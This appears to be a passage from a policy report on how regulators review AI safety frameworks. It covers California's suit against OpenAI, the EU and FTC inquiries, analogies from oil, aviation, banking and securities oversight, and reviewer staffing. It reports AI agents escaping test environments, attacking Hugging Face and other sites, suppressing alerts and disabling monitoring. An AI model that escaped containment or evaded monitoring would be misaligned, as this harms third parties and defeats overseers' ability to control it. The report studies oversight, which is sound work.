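In much of the case, the state compares OpenAI's public assurances with what its agents did. The assurances below are as the state describes them, and no court has tested its allegations.

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
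| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models breaking out | Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards of its public models while training and experimenting, and it broke its own internal policies |

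OpenAI will probably find the allegation about monitoring the hardest to answer, because by its own account it learned of the attack from the victim. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Testers routinely remove safeguards to measure a model's abilities, so the allegation about removing them is weaker than it sounds. The important question is whether OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were good enough to make up for the missing safeguards.

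An assurance of "constant oversight" is easier to disprove than one of "robust monitoring", because one unwatched session would be enough. The state's lawyers will need the exact words, date and audience of each assurance, and evidence of how OpenAI was running its tests on that date.

The alleged breach of internal policies is the part of the case closest to the scrutiny of safety plans. To prove it, the state would have to identify the policy in force at the time and compare it with records of the tests. For example, if a policy required someone to approve every test of a model without safeguards, investigators could check the records for each approval.

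### The legal claims, and the place of SB 53

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, among other things by misleading its customers and the public. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. The state argues that anyone with a computer connected to the internet is exposed to OpenAI's experiments and should not have to pay for protection from them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's summary of the law: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". If the court accepts this, a company could be liable for dangerous testing even if it had promised nothing. OpenAI could reply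 that it has since fixed the problem, so there is no continuing nuisance for a court to end.

The state did not bring either claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because California courts let the state treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

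Bonta's office has not said publicly why it chose the older laws, but they have several advantages over SB 53 in a case like this:

- SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI could argue that a general assurance about its test environments was about something smaller.
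- SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.
- SB 53 provides for fines. Under the older laws a court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules might not have helped much either. A developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 incidents may have been of neither kind, in which case OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report them to the state.

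The possible fines are hard to estimate because they depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading message, or every person who received one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly. But a court order on testing would probably affect the company more than any of these payments.

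### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

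The new safeguards include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring, according to Xinhua. OpenAI says the July incident did not affect its customer data or services.

OpenAI is right that the problem is not unique to it, since Anthropic had a similar incident the same summer. That might count in OpenAI's favour if a court has to decide what precautions were reasonable. It does little to rebut the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements were accurate. The company's openness after July does not settle that claim either, although it could persuade a judge that a less drastic order would be enough.

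In its statement, OpenAI says it cooperated with the subpoena, but the state says the company stonewalled. If the subpoena and OpenAI's replies become public, outsiders can compare what the state asked for with what it received. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some of the redactions, such as protecting the victims or keeping unfixed security flaws secret.

### The AI Office's information requests

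In Europe, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the break-ins. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal information requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission has since confirmed sending requests to both companies, but the claim that the documents were insufficient still comes from Euronews.

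Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests in two speeches in October without naming the companies. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Those requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the EU also sought more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based there. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. Under the AI Act, developers must deal with systemic risks "at Union level", so an attack that affected only American companies would be a weaker basis for a European case. California's complaint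 lists a German website, DseWiki, among the places OpenAI's agents reached, so the AI Office may already have at least one European victim to ask about.

The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply. OpenAI may therefore have answered the AI Office more fully than it allegedly answered California, but neither set of replies is public.

By 6 December, a Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or possibly January. Opening proceedings would not mean either company had broken the law, and any fine would come much later.

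### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may have trouble applying the AI Act to these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so that researchers can experiment without first meeting rules meant for products. Both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them, however badly the companies ran the tests.

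Bloomberg's sources set out the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives that view some support, because Article 55 requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, also calls for risk management throughout a model's life, though a voluntary code cannot extend the law's scope.

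As an exception, the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. This exception seems a poor fit for an accidental escape, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside one. The Commission could still argue that an attack on a live company took place in real-world conditions.

The Commission would have a better argument if it focused on models already on the market. A company might sell one model while testing its successor on the same computers, with the same monitoring. If the successor escaped and nobody noticed for days, the company would have learned something about its security that also matters for the model it sells. The AI Office could ask whether the company had updated its risk assessment for the model on sale. The duty to do so clearly applies, and the AI Office would be using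 the experiment only as evidence.

Officials also need to know which model versions were used in the test, because the exclusion for testing before release would not obviously cover a version already on sale in the EU. They can use an information request to demand the test records, which should identify the versions.

The companies might also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that ended before it had the power to fine. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, when the duties already applied but before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. This argument would not cover a failure to update a risk assessment after that date.

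If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, EU law has a large gap, because the AI Office would have little authority over how companies test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards switched off. California's claims concern OpenAI's business conduct and public statements. They do not depend on whether a model was on the market, so a research exemption like the EU's is not an issue there.

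### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry it began in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

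The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so its lawyers have much the same task as California's. They must find a statement that would mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters, and compare it with the company's records. Testimony helps when documents don't settle a question, such as whether an executive who approved a statement about testing had already heard about an escape.

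The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In privacy and data security cases, its orders have often required regular outside assessments for up to 20 years. A similar order against an AI company would give the FTC regular reports on the company's safety practices, even though Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

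Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any charges.

### Incidents or routine reading

The three inquiries began in different ways and have reached different stages. The times in the table run from 21 July, when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in.

| | California | EU AI Office | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
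| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in | The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, though requests also went to other leading developers | Not fully public; the FTC asked about safety incidents |
| Power used | Investigative subpoena, then a lawsuit under general state law | Information requests under the AI Act | Subpoenas and demands for testimony under consumer protection law |
| Time to action | Investigation within 7 weeks, subpoena after 10, lawsuit after 17 | Requests within about 12 weeks | Subpoenas confirmed after about 12 weeks |
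| Skills needed | Trial lawyers, investigators who can reconstruct an intrusion from agents' logs | AI Act lawyers, security engineers who can judge whether a test environment is isolated | Consumer protection lawyers, examiners who can question technical staff |
| Status on 6 December 2026 | Lawsuit pending | Assessing replies; formal proceedings reportedly close | Inquiry open, no charges announced |

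California's investigation clearly began with an incident. The FTC's probably did too, given what the agency asked for. The AI Office comes closest to routine supervision, because it sent its first requests to leading developers around the world, including, it seems, some that had reported no break-in. But it sent them within about ten weeks of its enforcement powers taking effect, and it asked, among other things, whether models could break out of their test environments. The summer's events probably influenced its questions.

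No government body is publicly known to have opened an inquiry because an official read a safety plan and found a fault in it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began when a private watchdog, rather than an official, did so.

A routine question might have exposed OpenAI's problem before the attack. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (2026). An official who had read OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments could have written to the company on 1 July and asked it to list every occasion since 1 January on which an agent reached a system outside its test environment, with who noticed and how long it took. If OpenAI knew about the earlier escapes by then, an honest answer would have included them.

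But OpenAI may not have known. Bonta alleges that it "ignored or missed" the signs. If staff ignored them, a formal question would have forced the company to admit to them or risk giving a misleading answer. If staff missed them, though, OpenAI could have sincerely answered that there had been none. The official would then have needed to ask how the company would detect an escape and have someone test whether the method worked, as outside testers later did with OpenAI's monitoring.

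No regulator was well placed to ask about the escapes on 1 July. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services was due to receive OpenAI's quarterly summaries of internal risk, but had no duty to review them. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI mentioned any of the escapes in them.

Officials' routine reading of frameworks may also achieve more than the public record shows. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, which it does not normally announce. If an official spotted a weak passage in a framework and the company quietly fixed it, nobody outside the Commission and the company would know.

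## How regulators in other industries handled company safety documents

AI regulators have barely begun to review safety plans routinely, but other regulators have checked similar company documents for decades. When regulators accept a flawed document and a disaster follows, an official inquiry often establishes who read it and what they missed. Inquiries into BP's oil spill plan, the Boeing 737 MAX and Britain's Nimrod aircraft found different weaknesses in how officials reviewed the documents. US bank and securities regulators have procedures for returning inadequate documents, and there is some evidence that companies improve them as a result.

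### BP's oil spill plan

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. More than four million barrels of oil then leaked from BP's Macondo well into the Gulf of Mexico. BP had a government-approved plan for spills in the Gulf, the *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), which it had revised in June 2009. The plan would look thorough to a casual reader. It opens with a quick guide full of forms, contact lists and practical instructions, such as how to estimate the volume of a slick from its colour.

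The full plan was 582 pages long and contained mistakes that almost anyone could have caught. *BP's Gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, an Associated Press analysis published in The Christian Science Monitor, found that the plan named Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005, as a wildlife expert. It also gave wrong phone numbers for other specialists and listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals as sensitive species, although none live near the Gulf. More seriously, the plan did not explain how to handle a deepwater blowout, in which oil escapes uncontrollably from a well on the seabed. PEER, a group that represents government environmental staff, pointed out this omission in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?*

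BP's most important claim, that its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, was harder to check. That was almost ten times the highest estimate of the flow from Macondo, according to IADC's *BP's Role*, an archived page from the official inquiry. At that rate the contractors could have collected the whole spill in under two weeks, but the oil quickly overwhelmed them. A reviewer could have asked for the largest amount they had ever recovered in a day and the conditions at the time.

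The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the official inquiry, examined how the government reviewed companies' oil spill response plans. The plans needed approval only from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. MMS did not routinely ask other agencies to comment on them, and it sent only a few for detailed environmental review. The public could not comment on the plans or read them after approval. MMS also shared few plans with NOAA, the government's ocean agency, whose marine scientists would surely have noticed that BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which do not live there.

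MMS could have noticed the mention of walruses without expert skill or special access. Reading the whole plan at two minutes a page would have taken about 20 hours, so lack of time is a poor excuse for missing it. Checking the recovery rate would have taken both skill and access, because someone who understood the equipment would have had to see it work. The Commission recommended that officials verify companies' abilities for themselves and that the Coast Guard, NOAA and the Environmental Protection Agency also approve the plans. MMS also lacked independence because it collected the government's revenue from drilling, and the Commission called for regulators with more political autonomy.

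Other oil companies' plans had the same faults. The Society of Environmental Journalists quotes a news report of a congressional hearing on five companies' plans, all written by one small Texas subcontractor. Three of the plans listed Lutz's phone number, and four mentioned protecting walruses. An official who compared the five plans would have quickly found the copied text and could then have asked each company which parts it had written for its own wells.

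### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had presented MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a modification of a system on the previous 737. The FAA therefore did not make it "an area of emphasis", according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

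During development, Boeing raised the furthest that its MCAS software could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA on its modifications to MCAS, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

The inspector general's 2020 report, quoted in Fox Business' *Boeing kept FAA in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*, found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training did not. The FAA representative who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes to MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

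A certification engineer could have read every document on file without finding the new figure. The engineer mainly lacked access to it, but would have learned it by talking to a colleague in flight testing. The engineer could also have asked Boeing to list everything about MCAS that had changed since the company first described it.

The inspector general's 2021 report found that the FAA "relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes" are significant, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Boeing did not identify MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software, as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. The report also found that the FAA had a "significant misunderstanding" of the software even though both it and Boeing had followed established processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

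Independence was a problem here too. The FAA let Boeing employees approve some designs on its behalf, and the inspector general had found evidence of "undue pressure" on them. According to AVweb, the FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations, which covered certification and its oversight of these employees.

AI developers also often decide which changes are important, as Google did with its improved Deep Think mode. In California, the developer is the first to judge whether a change to its framework is "material" and so needs a published justification. An official who waits for the developer to flag important changes is in the same position as the FAA.

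### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for the safety case exceeded £3 million.

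The RAF Nimrod's safety case described the aircraft as safe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He concluded that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports properly. Even an official who did not understand fuel systems could have seen from the number of open hazards that the work was unfinished, and asked how the aircraft could be safe.

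The ministry had plenty of access, because it operated the aircraft and paid for the document. It also had time to get it right, since the document took four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Above all, it lacked a sceptical reader. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, published as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that reorganisation and budget cuts at the ministry had also distracted people.

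The Nimrod flew for three decades with a fault that could destroy it, so officials should be careful about inferring safety from a system's past use. METR took some reassurance from the months that Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a major incident. That is evidence of safety, but it does not rule out a serious fault.

Other military safety cases had similar weaknesses. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists obscure language, excessive length and audits that looked only at process. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic's commitment to outside review had the last of these faults, because it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. According to Aerossurance, Haddon-Cave also criticised the routine use of consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about.

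Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", a change of emphasis similar to the one Ryan Greenblatt wants for AI. The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and he particularly welcomed its plan for an independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009). A new name might do some good, but having a safety authority that does not report to the team running the aircraft seems more likely to ensure that someone reads the case sceptically.

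### Bank resolution plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks in the US to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, read the plans. Like an AI safety framework, a living will describes what a company would do in an emergency that may never come, so reviewers have to judge it without seeing it work.

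In August 2014, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC criticised the plans of 11 large banks. They objected to unrealistic assumptions about how customers and trading partners would behave in a crisis, and to the banks' failure to simplify their structures. The FDIC declared the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not. The law required both agencies to agree before they could impose penalties, so the banks only had to improve their next plans, due in July 2015.

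The agencies were tougher the next time. In April 2016, they jointly found that the plans of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). The agencies sent each bank a letter listing its deficiencies and what it had to do about them by 1 October.

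If a bank failed to fix its deficiencies, the agencies could require it to hold more capital or more cash-like assets, or restrict its growth and activities. If it still had not complied after two years, they could make it sell parts of its business.

The agencies called less serious faults "shortcomings", which a bank had to address without facing the same penalties. *Agencies' Resolution Plan Feedback* (Ryan, Alix and colleagues, 2016) reports that all eight banks the agencies assessed had deficiencies, shortcomings or both. The distinction mattered enough that the Federal Reserve reissued Morgan Stanley's letter to correct a shortcoming it had mislabelled as a deficiency.

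The agencies sometimes disagreed. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016) describes how the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve accepted it, while the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's plan and the FDIC accepted it. Both agencies had read the same documents and applied the same legal standard. Requiring two agencies to agree before penalising a company protects it from one agency's mistake, but also lets it avoid penalties for a plan that one of them considers inadequate.

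The banks made concrete changes as well as rewriting their plans. For one bank, American Banker's *Why JPM, B of A, Wells Flunked Their Living Wills* lists a playbook for how the board would carry out its strategy, a second playbook for winding down its securities business, and a reduction in the number of legal entities. It is much easier for an official to check whether a playbook exists or count a bank's legal entities than to decide whether the bank has become "more resolvable".

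All eight banks sent in targeted revisions by the October deadline and had to make part of them public, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies post public sections of "targeted submissions" for eight firms* (2016) reports. In December the agencies accepted the fixes from four of the five banks that had failed. They found that the fifth, Wells Fargo, had not fixed all its deficiencies, and barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank filed again. This is good evidence that the deadline and penalties had an effect.

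This experience is weaker evidence that the plans would work, because none of these eight banks has failed since. Credit Suisse, which also had to file US plans, nearly collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over instead of carrying out the resolution they had planned. Supervisors can make a company produce a more detailed and better-argued plan and still not want to rely on it in an emergency.

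### Securities filings and comment letters

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reads far more documents than the bank agencies do. It must review the filings of every listed company at least once every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* (2019). If its staff find something unclear or possibly wrong, they send a comment letter. The company can supply more information, defend what it wrote or agree to change it. The correspondence continues until the staff are satisfied or refer the case to the SEC's enforcement lawyers.

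SEC staff can send a comment letter as soon as a passage puzzles them. They do not need evidence of wrongdoing, because the letter is not an accusation. The SEC later publishes the letters and the replies. Other companies seem to learn from them, since researchers have found that SEC scrutiny of one company also affects what its peers report.

The law requires the SEC to look more closely at some companies, including those with very large market values, volatile share prices or recent restatements (formal corrections of past accounts). Cassell, Dreher and Myers (2013), in *Reviewing the SEC's Review Process*, found that companies with low profits, complex businesses, weak governance or small audit firms were also more likely to receive a comment letter. They found that letters were more likely to lead to a restatement at smaller companies and those with small audit firms. Questions about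 accounting took longer and cost more to resolve than other questions.

Staffing limits what the SEC can do. More than 70% of listed companies end their financial year in December, so a large share of annual reports arrive at about the same time. Researchers who studied this rush found that the SEC sends fewer letters when it is busy and takes longer to send them, but concentrates on the worst problems. They found no sign that it missed more of the serious ones. This suggests that a regulator with too much to read can still do useful work if it chooses well what to read first.

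Most research finds that companies' disclosures and financial reports improve after a regulator reviews them, according to an overview by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016). For example, companies whose provisions for unpaid bills looked suspicious were more likely to receive letters about their accounting and to stop using those provisions to adjust their profits. If the letters caused the change, they affected the companies' conduct as well as the wording of their disclosures.

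Some evidence suggests that a regulator's review can make disclosures less useful. Ehinger (2020), in *SEC comment letter review and analyst ETR forecast accuracy*, studied cases in which the SEC had prompted companies to revise their tax disclosures. Afterwards, analysts' forecasts of the companies' tax rates became less accurate. The companies may have added text that satisfied the SEC but confused other readers, which is a risk for any regulator that asks for more detail.

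A comment letter can also be a warning sign. In *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters*, Ryans (2019) trained simple software on the words in the letters, and it could pick out those that tended to precede restatements and write-downs (reductions in the stated value of assets). The number of letters in an exchange was also informative in some settings. After a review, share prices responded more strongly to reported profits, a sign that investors trusted the figures more, but mainly when the letters had been about minor matters. Correspondence therefore seems to work well for tidying up sound accounts, but when the accounts are bad, it may do more to identify the problem than to fix it.

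None of these studies could assign letters at random. Companies that receive letters differ from those that do not, and some would have improved without one. But the studies cover many ordinary filings, so they are a better guide to the value of routine reading than any single disaster.

### How far the comparison holds

Inquiries work backwards from a disaster, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Four of the five oil companies' plans mentioned walruses, but only BP had the blowout. The mistake was evidence that MMS was not reading the plans carefully, but MMS could not have used it to tell which company was about to have an accident. Even a perfect plan would not have prevented the explosion, because the plan was about cleaning up spills. The Commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two of its contractors.

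The Nimrod is better evidence that good scrutiny of a document can save lives, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The 737 MAX falls somewhere between the two, because certification engineers would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known how powerful it had become, but they might not have demanded a redesign.

Inquiries also leave out successes, because no one appoints a commission to study a fire that an official prevented by asking a good question. The three failures therefore show how reviews can go wrong, but not how often they do.

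Most of these regulators could use standards that AI regulators do not have. SEC staff can compare a filing with detailed accounting rules, and aviation engineers can draw on decades of crash investigations and flight tests. SaferAI found that even the best AI frameworks are weak on risk analysis, so an official who asks an AI company to justify a threshold may have no accepted answer to compare with the reply.

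Living wills are the closest match in this respect. When Congress created them in 2010, nobody had an established method for writing one. The agencies developed their standards as they read successive plans, and by 2016 they were assessing the plans on seven elements, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*. A regulator can therefore start rejecting weak plans before the standards are settled, provided it explains what is wrong with them. But the bank agencies' examiners had supervised these banks for years and knew their finances well, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

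The difference in speed between bank reviews and AI development is harder to overcome. The agencies took more than nine months to respond to the living wills filed in July 2015, and banks then had five and a half months to fix them. Congress's auditors had already recommended longer gaps between filings so that the agencies could finish reading and the banks could act on the feedback. An AI developer might release several models and revise its framework more than once during a review cycle that long.

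| Document | When officials read it | What they can do if it is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank living will, 2015 round | Over nine months after filing | List the deficiencies, set a deadline, then restrict the bank or make it sell businesses |
| Listed company's filings | At least once every three years, after publication | Send letters until satisfied, or refer the case for enforcement |
| BP's spill plan | Before approval; BP's next review was due two years later | Refuse approval |
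| First safety framework under the EU's Code | Possibly only about a week before the model's release | Ask questions, evaluate the model or fine the developer |

AI regulators cannot simply copy the timetables of these regimes, a point made in some proposals to adapt them for AI. A review every three years would miss whole generations of models, and even an annual review might examine a plan the company had already replaced. An AI regulator would do better to review a plan whenever it changes and send its first questions within days.

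### What AI regulators can still use

Spot checks are the easiest practice to adopt. An official reviewing BP's plan could have phoned ten of the listed contacts in an afternoon. An official reviewing an AI company's framework could pick ten factual statements and ask for proof of each. If the company promises in its framework that someone is always available to shut down a misbehaving agent, the official could ask who was on duty at 3 a.m. last Sunday and what authority that person had. A wrong answer would show that the document was unreliable and needed a closer reading, though it would not prove that the company's models were dangerous.

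The 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator should decide for itself which changes matter. It could ask developers to list every change to a model, its safeguards and its tools since the last report, including changes they consider minor. The list would be long, so the regulator would need staff or software to sort it. Its teams would also need to share what they learn with each other. For example, if the staff testing a model notice that it has gained a new tool, they should tell the staff reading its safety case the same day.

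The Nimrod Review suggests starting with the unfinished parts of a safety case. Officials can count the hazards that its authors left open and the doubts they acknowledged but did not answer, as Google DeepMind's reviewers did. Officials should also ask any outside adviser which parts of the document it read and what it disagreed with, because an adviser with no disagreements may not have read closely.

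The review of banks' living wills shows how regulators can make a company respond. The agencies told each bank exactly what was wrong with its plan, set a deadline for fixing it and could credibly threaten penalties. The EU's AI Office has only some of these powers, since it probably cannot order a developer to redo a poor risk assessment. California's law has no procedure for sending a framework back to the developer for revision.

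A regulator without those powers could still write letters to companies, as the SEC does. It could ask about a vague sentence without accusing the company of anything, and publish the exchange after removing anything dangerous or secret. Other developers would then see which phrases drew questions. But the companies would have to be willing to answer, and companies answer the SEC partly because they know its enforcement lawyers can take over.

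## Staff and skills: what the work needs and what regulators have

To write useful letters to AI companies, a regulator needs people who know which questions to ask. On modest assumptions, about seven full-time staff could review the leading developers' main safety documents each year. The EU's AI Office has more than 40 people in its safety unit, which is probably enough for these reviews alone. But it also has to test models and investigate incidents, which take much more work, and it is unclear from the headcount how many of those 40 people can find the flaws in a safety argument.

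### Skills and the faults they catch

| Skill | Fault it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | A score that understates what the model can do | The invented 4% hacking score, from one attempt without tools |
| Biology or cybersecurity | A test that does not resemble real misuse | Exam questions used in place of laboratory work |
| Safety engineering | A conclusion that rests on an unsupported premise | Google DeepMind's assumption that severe harm requires exceptional stealth |
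| Security auditing | A false claim about who can get into a system, or what can get out | The test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from |
| Statistics | A result too weak to support the claim | Anthropic's staff survey, whose lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% |
| Investigation | An account of events that leaves something out | OpenAI's unexplained timing in adopting a narrower reading of its framework |
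| Law | A promise nobody can enforce, or a reply that avoids the question | "As appropriate" |

Regulators may need several of these people to check a single sentence in a model report. Suppose a company writes, "In 40 trials, the model never gave useful help with a biological weapon." A biologist might notice that the questions came from textbooks and skipped the laboratory steps where novices usually fail. An engineer would ask whether the model lacked the knowledge or had refused to share it. A statistician would calculate that the model might still help in up to about 7% of such trials. A lawyer would then turn these doubts into a precise request.

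Few lawyers are equally good at drafting requests, protecting trade secrets and proving in court that a statement misled people, so a regulator may need a different lawyer for each.

Somebody also has to coordinate the specialists. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* who could set the scope of research, track its progress and know "exactly when and to whom to escalate". A review team with ten days before a release needs someone like this, because otherwise the biologist's doubts may not reach the lawyer until after the model is released.

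### How many people the reading would take

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent roughly four person-months on one round of comments. If a regulator receives ten major documents a year and reviews each one twice at that rate, the work comes to:

10 documents × 2 rounds × 4 person-months = 80 person-months

That is 6.7 years of work, or nearly seven full-time reviewers. But staff also take leave, train and go to meetings. If each person has nine months a year for reviewing, the regulator needs about nine people.

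An estimate of ten documents is probably too low. Anthropic alone plans several risk reports a year and often revises its policy. If five developers each sent two revised frameworks and six model reports a year, that would be 40 documents.

Four person-months may be too high an estimate for a round, because some of the Google DeepMind reviewers were new to safety cases and the team had to reconstruct missing facts. If three experienced people each read a document for a week and then spent a few days comparing notes, a round would take about one person-month.

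| Assumption | Documents | Rounds | Person-months a round | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Quick reviews by experienced people | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| One more round | 10 | 3 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Every model report and revised framework | 40 | 2 | 4 | 26.7 |
| All 40, reviewed quickly | 40 | 2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Ten in full, and one quick round for the other 30 | 40 | 2 or 1 | 4 or 1 | 9.2 |

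The number of documents and the depth of each review affect the total most, since either could plausibly change it fourfold. A regulator has little control over how many documents arrive, but it can choose which to examine in full. Examining only some in full cuts the team needed for 40 documents from 27 people to about nine.

A quick reading may miss a serious fault. The US securities regulator seems to avoid this even when it is busy, but its staff have detailed accounting rules to guide them.

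Deadlines could raise the number of people needed far above the annual average. A full round of four person-months is about 17 weeks of work for one person. The EU's Code may leave officials only a week with a developer's first framework, so finishing the round before release would take about 17 people, even if they could divide the work perfectly. If a second developer released a model in the same week, the number would double. Officials could reduce this peak by studying a developer's existing documents between releases, leaving only the changes for the final week.

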